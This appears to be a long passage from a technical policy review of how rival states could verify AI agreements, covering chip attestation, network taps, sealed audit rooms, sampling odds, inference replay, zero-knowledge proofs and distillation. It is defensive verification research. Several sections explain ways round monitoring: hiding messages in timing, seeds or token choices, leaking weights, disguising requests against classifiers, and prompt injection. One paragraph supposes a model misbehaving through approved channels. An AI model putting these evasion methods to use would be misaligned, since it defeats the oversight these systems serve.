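The MIRI note agrees that today's chips are too vulnerable for a treaty to rely on but argues that most of the weaknesses are fixable. All complex systems have bugs, so a long list of known ones does not show that the whole approach is wrong. Years of attacks by friendly experts could make the hardware more trustworthy, as they have with other security technology.

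Commercial demand could pay for much of this work. Apple, Google and WhatsApp use trusted execution environments to assure customers that nobody at the company can read their AI requests. The app on a customer's phone already checks the server's attestation report, and an inspector could run much the same check. Projects such as OpenTitan publish open designs for security chips, some of which are already in commercial products. A shared open design might eventually reduce the need to trust any one country's manufacturers.

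This argument is strongest for the flaws that worry paying customers. The MIRI note concedes that companies gain little from making a privacy product withstand a hostile state. Governments would probably have to pay for that level of security themselves. The note also does not settle who should generate the chips' keys.

Another reason to keep working on attestation, according to Baker and colleagues, is that it provides the most direct view of what a chip is doing. Power meters and devices on network cables have to infer this from outside, so attestation could eventually leave the least room for error. Some security features have also improved with time. For example, publicly known methods of breaking the iPhone's start-up protection no longer work on phones with recent software. The UK AI Security Institute has already used confidential computing in a pilot of private safety tests with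 Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy tools.

Baker and colleagues do not recommend relying on current AI chips. Without a major effort, they expect cheats to find ways around the built-in features, though they say existing chips might turn out to be secure enough. They treat attestation as one of six independent layers of verification, alongside external sensors, whistleblowers and intelligence. A verifier that distrusts the prover's chips could also recompute a sample of the logged outputs itself.

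For now, attestation seems best used alongside other evidence, because a false report is harder to maintain if it also has to agree with the building's power use and with what the staff tell inspectors. Attestation on guarded machines could already be useful evidence for a domestic regulator. Rival states should give it little weight until both sides can inspect the chips and neither controls the keys alone.

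### Chips that do not attest

Even flawless attestation shows only what the attesting chips have done. It can't reveal a copy of the weights on a drive in a safe, because the drive runs no software and sends no reports. If the owner connects the drive to chips that lack attestation or have it turned off, the model will run as usual, and the declared data center's certificates will still be accurate.

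Compliance locks could prevent this only if nearly every chip capable of running the model had one. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia would ship between 1.5 and 2 million H100s in 2024 alone. Those chips have no such lock, and any sixteen that inspectors failed to trace could run a one-terabyte model.

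## Designs for logging what a restricted model is used for

An agreement that lets a model keep running for only a few purposes needs a record of what people use it for. With attestation, the chips produce that record themselves. A *network tap* works from outside the chips and fingerprints everything that passes along a cable, so it can also be used with older chips that cannot attest. The verifier stores the fingerprints and later picks some of the traffic at random. Computers in a sealed room then examine that traffic and report only whether it broke the rules.

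### From a request to a fingerprint

In the system that Cankaya outlines, a customer's request to a restricted model enters the data center over a tapped cable, and the answer leaves over the same cable. The tap is too simple to detect where a request or answer begins or ends, so it cuts the whole stream of data, including other customers' requests and engineers' commands, into slices and hashes each slice.

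The verifier receives only the hashes, not the chemist's question. The prover keeps the original data and writes an index, or *manifest*, of which slices belong to which request. The verifier doesn't have to trust the manifest, because the computers in the sealed room can check each entry against the data.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for such a tap for two sides that distrust each other's electronics. The verifier supplies the processor that computes the hashes. A passive splitter, which can be as simple as two glass fibers fused together, gives the prover a copy of everything this processor sends out. The prover recomputes the hashes to confirm that nothing else is leaving. The hashes then pass through a relay controlled by the prover, which forwards them at regular times so that the verifier's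 processor cannot signal through its timing. Another splitter lets the verifier confirm that the relay has changed nothing.

A cheating prover might smuggle out the results of forbidden work in parts of the traffic that the tap does not hash. For example, network connections begin with random numbers, and the prover could choose these to encode a message. The device therefore overwrites them with a combination of random numbers from the two sides. Each side commits to its number before either reveals one. The device also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule.

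A prover could still send hidden information by breaking off answers at chosen points and blaming faulty hardware. Cankaya and colleagues expect about 96 genuine failures a day in a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, and that many interruptions could carry roughly 1,000 bits. The answers themselves could hide far more, and preventing this depends on whether the verifier can reproduce them exactly.

The prover must also have no way of communicating with the chips that bypasses the taps. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* cites a laboratory attack that used radio signals from a computer's memory to send about 1,000 bits per second over three meters. At that speed, a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years to leak, but a 20-kilobyte answer would take less than three minutes. Slow leaks therefore matter more for rules about how a model is used than for rules about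 where its weights are. The low speed still limits the scale of cheating, since leaking even 0.1 percent of the output of a 100,000-GPU cluster would require at least 1.6 megabits per second.

### What taps and storage cost

Taps are cheapest at the boundary between a data center and the outside world, where they can capture every request and answer. Cankaya estimates that a site with 200,000 GPUs running at full capacity for customers would send about 600 gigabits per second across that boundary, and then allows for 100 times as much. The taps would need about 150 programmable chips and 300 optical transceivers, costing $885,000 in total, compared with about $9.3 billion for the data center.

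| Where the taps sit | What they can show | Share of data-center cost |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary with the outside world | Requests, answers and engineers' commands | Under 0.01% |
| Network between chips and storage | Which models and data the chips load, and when they save checkpoints | 0.3–0.5% |
| Network between chips | Random samples of the calculations | 0.2–1.5% |

Taps inside the data center cost more because the chips exchange far more data with one another and with storage than with customers. Taps on the storage network could show that someone had loaded an unapproved model, but not that an approved one was doing undeclared work. Taps between chips could help detect such work, although optical taps miss data sent over copper cables inside a rack. All these figures cover only materials, and guards and other measures to stop people from bypassing the taps would cost extra.

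The prover also has to store the original data. Cankaya and colleagues assume 100,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens per second, with about 200 bytes of formatting around every token. A year's records would fill 1,260 petabytes. Storing them on 28-terabyte hard drives at €500 each would cost about €22.5 million, less than one percent of the cost of such a data center. The formatting is deliberately wasteful, and compressing the data or storing several tokens together would greatly reduce the total.

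Stock exchanges already use similar equipment. Deutsche Börse installed 60 devices in Frankfurt to capture and timestamp trading traffic, and regulators rely on such records because some traders try to hide what they do. The AI version is much less mature. When Cankaya and colleagues published their design in April 2026, they had a software simulation that handled 39 megabits per second but had not yet built the device.

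### Inside the audit room

The verifier checks a record by sending the record's hash into the audit room over a one-way link. The room is inside the prover's data center, so confidential data never has to leave the site. Cankaya recommends at least three small groups of computers, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. The groups should differ in supply chain and software, so that a single flaw is unlikely to affect all of them. The setup might fit into three racks.

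If the verifier picks the chemist's request, the prover sends the original slices, the matching manifest entries and the technical details of how the model ran. Each group of computers hashes the slices, reassembles the request and the answer, and runs the model again to check whether the result is the same. A screening program then checks whether the request was allowed. The trusted computers can refuse to run any program that the prover and verifier have not both signed, which should stop the verifier from secretly searching for trade secrets.

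Running the model again takes powerful AI chips, which are too complex for either side to vet fully. A small trusted computer therefore gives these chips the inputs but withholds the prover's claimed answer. A rigged chip cannot copy the answer, so it can only pass by doing the calculation.

If all the groups agree that the record complies, only the hash the verifier asked about leaves the room. If they agree on a violation, they release the hashes of the suspicious data. An audit can also stop before the groups reach a verdict. A prover that cannot produce the original data, or produces data that doesn't match the hash, fails outright. If the model gives a different answer the second time, the prover may have lied about the work or the equipment may have malfunctioned, so the parties must investigate. They must also investigate if the groups disagree, in which case no verdict leaves the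 room.

Even a disagreement can leak information, because a rigged computer on the verifier's side could cause one on purpose to signal a single bit. Cankaya wants the parties to agree in advance on how many disagreements they will tolerate.

### How many records to check

Suppose the prover puts the model to *k* forbidden uses and the verifier audits each record with probability *q*. The chance that at least one forbidden use comes up for audit is

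1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*.

If 1 percent of requests are sampled at random (*q* = 1 percent) and 300 requests are forbidden (*k* = 300), the chance of sampling at least one forbidden request is 95 percent. But a single forbidden request has a 99 percent chance of being missed. Sampling is therefore much better at exposing a large project, such as automated AI research, than one question about a weapon.

Cankaya uses the same formula to calculate an upper limit on the share of forbidden work. If 300 random checks find no forbidden work, the verifier can be 95 percent confident that less than 1 percent of the work was forbidden, however large the data center. With 10,000 clean checks, the limit falls to 0.03 percent. But the example fleet of 200,000 GPUs handles about 17 billion requests a day, so 0.03 percent would still be 5 million requests a day. If only 300 of the day's requests were forbidden,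 10,000 checks would have about a 1 in 5,700 chance of including one. Raising the chance to 95 percent would take 170 million checks a day.

A model with a short list of permitted uses should be easier to audit because it handles fewer requests. If a research institute sent 10,000 requests a day and the verifier checked 1,000 of them, the audited share *q* would be 10 percent. If the institute sent 30 forbidden requests, the verifier would then have a 96 percent chance of auditing at least one.

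All these figures assume that the judge, whether a program or a person, recognizes a forbidden use on seeing it. If the judge recognizes only a fraction *s* of them, the chance of detection is

1 − (1 − *qs*)^*k*.

With *s* = 50 percent, the chance of detection falls from the original 95 percent to 78 percent. That figure is still optimistic because it assumes the judge's mistakes are independent. A judge that misses one disguised request will probably miss the next one with the same disguise. Suppose the judge always sees through half of the possible disguises and never sees through the rest, and the cheat picks one at random for the whole project. The chance of detection is then 48 percent.

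| Share of forbidden uses the judge recognizes | Detection if mistakes are independent | Detection if one disguise works every time or never |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 95% |
| 50% | 78% | 48% |
| 10% | 26% | 10% |

Cankaya notes that attackers can test their methods in secret on a replica of the verification system. A state with a copy of the screening program could try disguises until one worked, rather than picking one at random. Checking more records would then hardly help.

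### Deciding whether a purpose was permitted

For Cankaya and colleagues, the hardest violation to detect is the secret use of an approved model for a forbidden purpose. In such a request, the model is on the list, the hashes match and the answer is the one the model gave, so only the content could reveal the violation. Their design supplies the evidence but does not include a way to judge whether the declared work was allowed.

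Approved lists avoid most of the difficulty of judging whether a use is permitted. The audit room can hash a model's weights and compare the result with a list, which requires no judgment. A list of tasks can work almost as well if the tasks are narrow. For example, an agreement might allow a model to read medical scans and return one of five labels, and a simple program could reject everything else. But few governments would insist on keeping a powerful general model for such a narrow task. If the list includes a broad entry like "medical research", someone has to decide whether a particular chemistry experiment counts.

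A classifier, which today would probably be another AI model, could make that decision for millions of records. Cankaya describes several early versions. Hausenloy and Li built an inspector from Anthropic's Claude that reads a record and returns a verdict, a confidence level and its reasons. In their demonstration, it used power and memory readings to distinguish training from inference and to estimate a model's size, which is much easier than judging purpose. Anthropic's Clio analyzes how customers use Claude and has detected coordinated misuse, but Anthropic deliberately does not let it trigger enforcement automatically. In a third system, Agentic Witnessing, an AI auditor reads private files and may answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error".

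Cankaya gives no error rates for judging purpose and lists the precision of such classifiers as an open question. Another open question is whether they can resist *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions to the classifier in the text under review. The prover has some advantage here because it controls what goes into the requests. But the records last, so the verifier can recheck this year's traffic next year with a better classifier, and a cheating prover would need a disguise that also works against future classifiers. This deters cheating only if the penalty comes soon enough to matter.

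People may understand an unusual research project better than a classifier does, but they are slow and they remember what they read. If a reviewer needed ten minutes per record, reviewing 10,000 records a day would take more than 200 people. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), human-led audits also require some access and trust, which are both scarce between rivals. Cankaya wants to avoid manual inspection where possible, for both scale and secrecy. Human reviewers could more realistically examine the few records that a classifier flags.

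When the same work could serve both a permitted and a forbidden purpose, neither people nor software can tell from a transcript which one it is for. Suppose an agreement allows safety research but bans work that makes AI more capable, and a researcher asks the model for a better way to detect wrong answers. The method could help expose a deceptive model, but it could also provide a better training signal for a stronger one. The transcript would be identical in both cases, so a more skilled reviewer would not help.

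A developer may also do the forbidden part of the work on chips that are not logged. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts many tasks and is then trained on the attempts that scored well. Most of the computing can go into the attempts, which are ordinary inference. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* describes a developer that runs the attempts on the 95 percent of its chips that are under verification and calculates the updates in hidden data centers. This developer would have to upload new versions of the model repeatedly, among other obstacles, and its logged outputs would not match those of the declared model. If it instead used an approved model to produce the training material, the outputs would match, and the log might show only a large number of programming exercises.

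Negotiators could reduce these problems by regulating things that leave clearer evidence than purpose does. They could require each research project to register a plan in advance, so that the judge only has to decide whether a request fits the plan. They could also limit how many requests a project may make and who receives the results. The hardest decision would then come at approval, when experts from both sides could debate a few hundred plans instead of millions of transcripts. They might still disagree about which safety research is too dangerous to allow.

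### What the verifier could learn

A hash hides its contents only if they are hard to guess. If each hash covered a single token in a predictable wrapper, the verifier could compute the hashes of all 200,000 or so possible tokens and find the one that matches. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one fast specialized chip could uncover meaningful passages of up to about seven tokens within a month. They recommend putting at least ten tokens into each message or hashing many messages together, for example 100 data packets per hash.

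The audit room is a greater risk for the prover because computers that the verifier trusts process readable weights and customer data there. Cankaya thinks small leaks from the prover's own servers may be tolerable, but that even a few bits leaked from the audit room could matter. But the room is small, so the prover can guard it much more closely than a whole data center.

Customers also lose some privacy, even if the verifier learns nothing about them, because the prover has to keep their requests in a form it can decrypt, for as long as the agreement requires. Cankaya acknowledges that this conflicts with the privacy that AI services promise when they use trusted execution environments.

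### False alarms and who explains them

When a record fails an audit, the data don't show why. The prover may have cheated, a cosmic ray may have flipped a bit in memory, or the screening program may have misclassified an unusual request. Cankaya warns that the threat of detection won't deter cheating if a prover can pass off every violation as a malfunction, and that the agreement will soon collapse if the verifier treats every malfunction as a violation.

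Cankaya argues in a draft that random sampling can deter a covert adversary because the verifier has to catch it only once. The most serious objection in the LessWrong discussion of the draft concerned false alarms. One commenter replied that AI judges would raise many of them, which a cheat could use to persuade the verifier to disregard alarms. Another added that a cheat might not try to avoid the samples, and could instead keep its violations within the normal range of errors until the verifier grew used to ignoring them.

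Suppose, as an invented but plausible example, that the audit room checks 10,000 records a day and wrongly flags one honest record in 1,000, which makes about ten false alarms a day. If one record in 10,000 is forbidden and the judge recognizes half of those, the room catches a real violation every two days on average, so only about one alarm in 21 is genuine.

A second review by people would help a great deal, since they could handle ten or eleven alarms a day. If they dismissed 99 percent of the false alarms and none of the real ones, five in six of the remaining alarms would be real. But the prover would have to let the reviewers read the flagged records, and the reviewers would have to avoid repeating the classifier's mistakes.

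The second commenter thought that no procedure could overcome the judge's error rate, because that rate limits what any investigation could establish. That goes a little too far, since investigators can also question staff, request related records and look for a pattern over several months. Still, the draft doesn't explain how investigators would reach a conclusion. It calls for tests to find out which false alarms are common, and for an agreed series of steps, each revealing more, that must end in a finding of technical error or malice. Cankaya regards what happens in an investigation as partly a political question and leaves it open.

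Rival states have no court to settle such disputes. The third party's computers in the audit room could help show whether a calculation was wrong, but not whether somebody meant to cheat. A standing commission of experts from both sides might investigate alarms before either government made a public accusation. It would work best if most alarms had ordinary technical explanations that both sides could check.

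### Other objections

Commenters also pointed out that taps don't help with data centers the verifier doesn't know about. Cankaya agreed that this problem is very important and has to come first, but called it more political than technical and left it out of the design.

Another commenter asked about a case in which both governments comply but the AI model itself misbehaves. A model pursuing its own aims through approved channels would leave a log in which every hash matched. The threat of punishment might not deter it, because it may not care what happens after it is caught. A judge that reads the content could still notice the misbehavior, but the design assumes that the cheater is a human organization.

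Another commenter thought the whole plan too ambitious for now and preferred a crude early warning system based on measurements that cloud companies already collect. These measurements could be used to classify activity as training, inference or "potentially training", and the last category would lead to an inspection. This system would be quicker to set up and could help enforce a ban on training. It would provide little evidence that a model was used only for permitted purposes, because permitted and forbidden uses of a finished model are both inference.

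The longest exchange was about the burden of rerunning the model. One commenter argued that a single unpredictable component in the software would prevent an exact match, and that developers would move serious work to unmonitored chips to avoid the burden. Cankaya answered that common inference software already gives identical results under fixed conditions. The commenter agreed about inference but not about training, where each step depends on all the earlier ones and a spot check that uses little compute is harder to arrange.

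## Experiments: can logged inference be recomputed or proved?

The audit room works only if the verifier can rerun a logged request and get the same answer, but in practice the answer often changes. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a large Qwen model gave 80 different answers to the same request over 1,000 runs, even though the software always chose the highest-scoring token. A prover could blame this variation for any failed audit. Researchers have since tried to remove the variation, measure how much of it is normal, or replace the rerun with a mathematical proof.

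### Why the same request can give different numbers

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and then rounds 1,008 up to 1,010.

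A GPU splits each long sum among many small processing units and then combines the partial results. The split depends on the type of chip, the software version and the *batch size*, which is the number of requests the chip is processing together. Different splits can give slightly different totals, and when two candidate tokens have almost equal scores, that difference can change which one the model picks. Every later token depends on that choice, so two runs of the same prompt then diverge. Batch size rises and falls with customer traffic, so the output looks random to anyone who has not recorded the batch size.

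### Exact replay

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) tested whether the variation is random. Cankaya ran unmodified copies of vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, two common programs for running models, on rented Nvidia GPUs. The settings that force repeatable results were left off because they slow the software down. Cankaya then compared numbers from inside the models, typically on inputs of about 10,000 tokens.

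Repeated runs matched to the last bit once five things were the same:

- the GPU model
- the versions of all the software
- the number format of the weights and the routine that unpacks them
- the way the GPUs shared each layer's calculations
- the batch size

In one series, ten runs on each of seven Nvidia products showed no variation within any product. Two A100s from different cloud companies also produced identical results. The number of other requests in a batch affected the results, but their content never did. A prover would therefore have to log one extra whole number for each model step, since the other four conditions rarely change while a service is running.

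Some models with integer weights were an exception. Cankaya traced the problem to routines that use *atomic additions*, in which parallel threads add their results to a shared total in whatever order they finish. That order changes from run to run because it depends on details such as memory traffic and chip temperature. Qwen3 8B gave varying results with one such routine and identical results with another, so an agreement could ban only the routines that cause variation.

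A verifier may not own the prover's type of chip, or may not trust one. Cankaya therefore wrote an emulator, a program that runs on ordinary processors and imitates every rounding step of a GPU. It correctly predicted every bit of the tested calculations in one type of block of Qwen3-4B, a small model, for four Nvidia chips from three generations (the A100, L40, L40S and H100). In a test of the more complicated attention block, it made no errors in 71 million numbers. Its emulation of a complete pass through all 36 layers also matched the A100.

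The emulator failed on some very short inputs. With 100 tokens on an H100, Nvidia's software switched to a proprietary routine, and 37.9 percent of the numbers in one step didn't match. The emulator also doesn't yet handle mixture-of-experts models or chips from other makers. Cankaya expects the method to extend to both, but a Chinese data center running Huawei chips would need an emulator that nobody has built. Training is harder to replay than inference because more of its standard routines use atomic additions.

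Emulation is slow, but the verifier needs to check only a sample. Cankaya considers a daily check of 3,200 sequences of 6,000 tokens each, from a model that uses 100 billion weights per token. The arithmetic alone would keep about three server processors busy, and emulating the rounding would require at least ten times as many. If the prover had misreported one record in 1,000, the sample would have a 96 percent chance of including at least one false record.

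Exact replay can also expose cheating that an approximate comparison would miss. Suppose a prover reports a batch of four requests but ran eight, four of them forbidden. The extra requests can change the rounding in the results of the declared ones. When Cankaya replayed work on a different generation of GPU, the effect of batch size was no larger than the effect of the hardware, so the false report would have gone unnoticed. An exact replay can detect the false batch size, though not always, because some neighboring batch sizes gave identical results and batch size had no effect on the processing of prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens.

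Developers can also use routines whose results do not depend on batch size. Cankaya cites a 2025 report in which Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, put the resulting loss of output at about 20 percent. In 2026, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported minimal overhead for the routines in its V4 models, so lost output now looks like a weak objection. But these routines also erase the evidence of extra requests in a batch. Cankaya suggests that an agreement might require a prover to use batch-sensitive routines to preserve that evidence.

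### Approximate replay

If the verifier cannot reproduce every bit, it can still ask whether a difference is small enough to be rounding. Karvonen and colleagues do this by fixing the random part of text generation. A model gives each possible next token *i* a score *s*(*i*), and common software then calculates

*z*(*i*) = *s*(*i*) + *T* × *g*(*i*)

and picks the token with the highest *z*. Here *g*(*i*) is a random number and *T*, the "temperature", sets how much the randomness counts. The random numbers come from a starting value called a seed. A verifier who knows the seed can regenerate them exactly, so that only the scores can still vary.

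The verifier runs the whole logged answer through a trusted copy of the model, which can score all the tokens in one pass, several times faster than generating the answer again. At each position, the verifier subtracts the *z* of the logged token from the highest *z*. The difference is zero if the logged token is also the trusted copy's top choice, small if it nearly tied with the top choice, and large if its *z* was far below the highest.

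In tests on three models with 8 to 30 billion weights, more than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly when both sides followed the rules. The most relevant cheat Karvonen and colleagues tried was replacing the model with a copy compressed to four bits per weight. After 300 tokens, the test distinguished the original model from the compressed copy with a score above 0.999, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. A subtler change, compressing only the model's working memory of the conversation, took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

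A completely different model should be easier to catch, because many more of its tokens would differ. A version tuned to behave differently on one subject might be harder to catch, because requests on other subjects would look normal. The test is also less sensitive when honest provers use several types of GPU. With that mix of GPUs, the main version of the test missed a change in sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 on the 30-billion-weight model.

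If the prover also records small fingerprints of the model's internal calculations, the verifier can detect the four-bit copy from as few as two tokens. But these fingerprints show only that the approved model processed the text. A dishonest prover could write an answer by other means, then run the approved model over it to get valid fingerprints, so the verifier still needs the seed test.

Unintentional bugs can also trigger alarms. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug in Anthropic's service that degraded its answers for weeks before anyone found it.

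### How much a cheat can hide in the variation

Whatever variation the verifier tolerates, a cheat can use to send messages. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, calculated how much. They imagine a hacked server that smuggles out a model's weights by adjusting the wording of ordinary answers. If the verifier would accept any of *A*(*t*) different tokens at position *t*, the whole answer can hide at most

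log₂ *A*(1) + log₂ *A*(2) + log₂ *A*(3) + …

bits. A position where only one token is acceptable adds nothing. On a Qwen model with 30 billion weights, Rinberg and colleagues reduced the information a cheat could send to less than 0.5 percent of what it could send unchecked. If a server sends out a terabyte of text a day, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of one. The paper gives the false-alarm rate as below 1 percent in one place and 0.01 percent in another, a gap that matters to a service that produces billions of tokens.

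In these experiments, rounding left the next token undecided at only about 2 percent of positions. If a cheat could choose between two tokens at each of these positions, they could hide 20,000 bits per second in the output of a service that produces a million tokens per second. At that rate, leaking a terabyte would take more than 12 years, but leaking a 20-kilobyte answer to a forbidden question would take eight seconds. Rinberg and colleagues warn that a cheat might also find prompts with more undecided positions.

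Exact replay would close this channel, provided the prover cannot choose the seeds, which could themselves carry a message. Both methods also need a trustworthy log. Rinberg and colleagues assume a trustworthy log, an honest checking server and no hidden ways to communicate. Under an agreement, the network taps and the audit room would have to ensure these conditions.

### Proofs that keep the weights secret

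Replay requires readable weights in the audit room, which rival states may refuse to allow. With a zero-knowledge proof, the weights can stay with the prover. The prover publishes a fingerprint of the weights, then expresses the calculation behind an answer as a huge system of equations. If any step is false, the equations fail at almost every point the verifier might choose at random, so a few spot checks are enough to expose the error.

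Until recently, such proofs were far too slow to be practical. Karvonen and colleagues cite zkLLM, a 2024 system that took 803 seconds to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion weights. Four systems from autumn 2026 are much more practical.

| System | Main test | Proving time | Does the proof hide the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion weights | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches on one GPU | Yes |
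| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion weights | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens on one GPU | No |
| Sampled Layerwise Proofs | Llama-2-70B, 70 billion weights | 1,259 seconds for 5 of 163 parts, on ordinary processors | No |
| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3-0.6B, 0.6 billion weights | 450 seconds for a sample of the work, on one GPU | Intended, but the security proof is incomplete |

FlashProve is Anthropic's prototype for provable inference on MoE models. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) lists checking compliance with AI pacing requirements as one possible use. Anthropic released the code in November, and *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that a proof costs 70 to 95 times as much as the inference.

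According to Solberg's (2026) comparison in *Sable*, a FlashProve proof checks only one token by default. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard. A Sable proof covers the whole reply, including the random choices and where the model stopped, but takes 41 to 50 times as much computation as inference. Each proof also reveals a little about the weights, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a secret model's weights. Sable therefore suits cases where the weights are already public or where a regulator allowed to see them checks the proofs.

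Another difficulty is that FlashProve, Sable and Sampled Layerwise Proofs all replace the model's usual arithmetic with exact integers, which changes its behavior. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B picked the same top token as the original at 86.3 percent of positions in a standard text. Integer versions of two Qwen3 models stayed within two percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics, so the loss of accuracy may be tolerable. But the proofs would not cover answers that a developer's ordinary service had already given, so the developer would have to run the integer version from the start.

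In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) tries to avoid this by proving that randomly chosen steps of the ordinary calculation were correct to within rounding error. At the default settings, a prover could falsify just under half of the computation or just under half of the tokens without being caught. Song chose these settings to catch companies that secretly serve customers a cheaper model, which would make nearly every step incorrect. The settings are far too loose for an agreement, since a prover could hide messages in the falsified tokens. Lowering the tolerance to 10 percent would make a proof take about 6.6 times as much computation.

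### Why a high cost per proof may not matter

A verifier doesn't need a proof of every answer. If a proof costs *c* times as much as the inference it covers and the prover has to prove a fraction *q* of its answers, the extra computing is

*c* × *q*.

With *c* = 50, proving one answer in 10,000 adds 0.5 percent to the prover's compute. The verifier's confidence depends on the number of proofs, as in other random audits. If 3,000 randomly chosen answers all pass, the verifier can be 95 percent confident that fewer than one in 1,000 are false. At Sable's speed, 3,000 proofs of 4,096 tokens each would occupy four GPUs for most of a day. The largest models would need many more GPUs, but a site with 100,000 could probably spare them. Customers would not have to wait, because the prover can produce the proofs hours later.

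The prover must commit to all its answers before it learns which ones the verifier will check. Lim and Yong's system, Sampled Layerwise Proofs (*Seal, Then Sample*, 2026), records a fingerprint of the data at each boundary between parts of the model, then chooses a few parts to prove. If the choice depends only on those fingerprints, a dishonest prover can keep changing a false record until the sample misses the false part. Lim and Yong measured 12.5 milliseconds per attempt on GPT-2, a small older model. The random choice therefore has to come from the verifier or a public source after the prover has handed over its fingerprints.

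Proving only some parts of each answer saves more work but catches fewer small falsifications. In the test with Llama-2-70B, the system always proved the first and last parts and picked three of the other 161 at random. If one of those 161 parts were false, an audit would have a 1.9 percent chance of selecting it, and it would take 160 audits of answers with the same falsification to reach a 95 percent chance of catching it. Swapping in a different model would be much easier to detect, because nearly every part would be false. Lim and Yong also ran their tests with security parameters that could be exploited by whoever generated them, so rival states would first have to create new ones together.

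### Testing whether a site is training

Some agreements would let a site run models but not train them. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, a 2026 conference paper, proposes a test of compliance that does not require developers to reveal confidential information or stop serving customers. A workload is *compartmentalized* if it consists of many small, separate jobs, each of which someone could reproduce from a fixed starting point with little data and computing.

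Inference naturally has this property. Reproducing an answer requires the frozen model and the request, and even a million-token request is only about two megabytes. Training is different because each step starts from weights that the previous steps changed. Reproducing one late step of a trillion-weight model would require either the current weights, which take up two terabytes at two bytes each, or a rerun of all the earlier steps. The paper argues that no data center could pass its tests while doing a frontier training run, even with an algorithm designed to cheat.

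A cruder test limits how much data can pass between groups of machines. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) calculates that each training update for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights, would be 1.34 terabytes, and that there might be a new update every ten seconds. A group of 72 GPUs using the same model to answer requests would exchange only about 1.4 megabytes per second with anything outside the group.

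In a project supervised by a MIRI researcher, Sarbakysh and Moskvin measured the traffic between two connected machines with two A100s each. Training sent 2 to 3 gigabytes per second between the machines. Answering text requests sent about 10 kilobytes per second, and generating images peaked at around 700 kilobytes per second. They concluded that a limit of one megabyte per second would let inference continue but prevent training from finishing in a reasonable time. Loading a model exceeded the limit, so a real system would need an exception for loading.

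They also tested DiLoCo, a training method that lets each machine work alone for hundreds of steps before sharing its results. It cut total traffic from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but the machines still exchanged data in bursts of 150 to 200 megabytes per second, well above the limit. Better methods might need less bandwidth, but under a cap of one megabyte per second, a single uncompressed DeepSeek-R1 update would take more than 15 days to send.

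The trial did not test determined cheating. The monitoring program ran on the prover's own machines, so the prover could have faked its readings. It also took a reading only every 15 seconds, so short bursts of data could get through until they totaled more than two gigabytes in an hour. A physical limit on how much data the cables could carry would fix both problems, if inspectors could confirm that no other connections existed.

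Even a perfect cap would allow small training jobs inside one group of machines, which a prover could use to tune a permitted model for a forbidden purpose. Reinforcement learning is also difficult to block because, as *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* points out, it needs little communication. Neither the cap nor the compartmentalization test is meant to detect forbidden use of a finished model.

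### What a matching replay leaves out

A successful replay shows that the declared weights produce a particular answer from a particular request. It cannot show why someone made the request or whether the log includes everything the chips did. Cankaya's system overview therefore combines replay with physical monitoring, memory wiping and an account of how the site used its computing resources.

Replay helps with that accounting because it shows roughly how much computing each logged request needed. If the logged requests account for only 70 percent of what the chips could have done, the verifier can ask about the rest. Some unused capacity is normal, since chips wait for data and demand falls at night. A cheater could use that capacity to run hidden copies of a model, but the results would still have to leave the site past the taps or through the small hidden channels that exact replay is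 meant to close.

The largest gap is that every replay and proof at the monitored site can succeed while a hidden copy of the same model answers forbidden questions at another site. Replay can still help confine large-scale forbidden work to chips that inspectors have not found.

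## Experiments: what a sealed model gives away through permitted outputs

Inspectors can use replay and network taps to determine which model wrote an answer, but not what the recipient does with it. The recipient might train another model on such answers, which is called *distillation*. The model that supplies the answers is the *teacher*, and the model that learns from them is the *student*. Under an agreement, the teacher might be a sealed model with a short list of permitted uses, and the student an unsealed model on chips that inspectors have never seen. The student could then gain some of the teacher's abilities even though the teacher's weights stayed sealed.

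### How one model learns from another

In the original form of distillation, from 2015, the student learns to match the probabilities that the teacher gives to possible answers. ByteByteGo's *How Big Models Teach Small Models to Be Smart* describes a simpler form, now the most common, in which the teacher writes examples and the developer trains the student on them like any other text. Anyone who can question the teacher can do this, even through an ordinary online service.

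A student model still learns faster from another model's output probabilities than from its text alone. With the probabilities, a developer can correct every token the student writes, while reinforcement learning gives one score for a whole attempt. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) cites a developer that got better results this way than with reinforcement learning, using about a tenth of the GPU hours. A sealed model should therefore release its answers without their probabilities.

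### What a small set of examples can teach

The best-known small experiment is *s1* (2025), which collected 59,000 samples and kept 1,000. Each sample paired a question with a *reasoning trace*, a record of the steps a model takes toward an answer. The traces came from a Google Gemini model and were used mainly to train Qwen models with 32 billion weights. A later version used traces from DeepSeek-R1 instead, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026). Training on the 1,000 examples was enough to produce strong reasoning.

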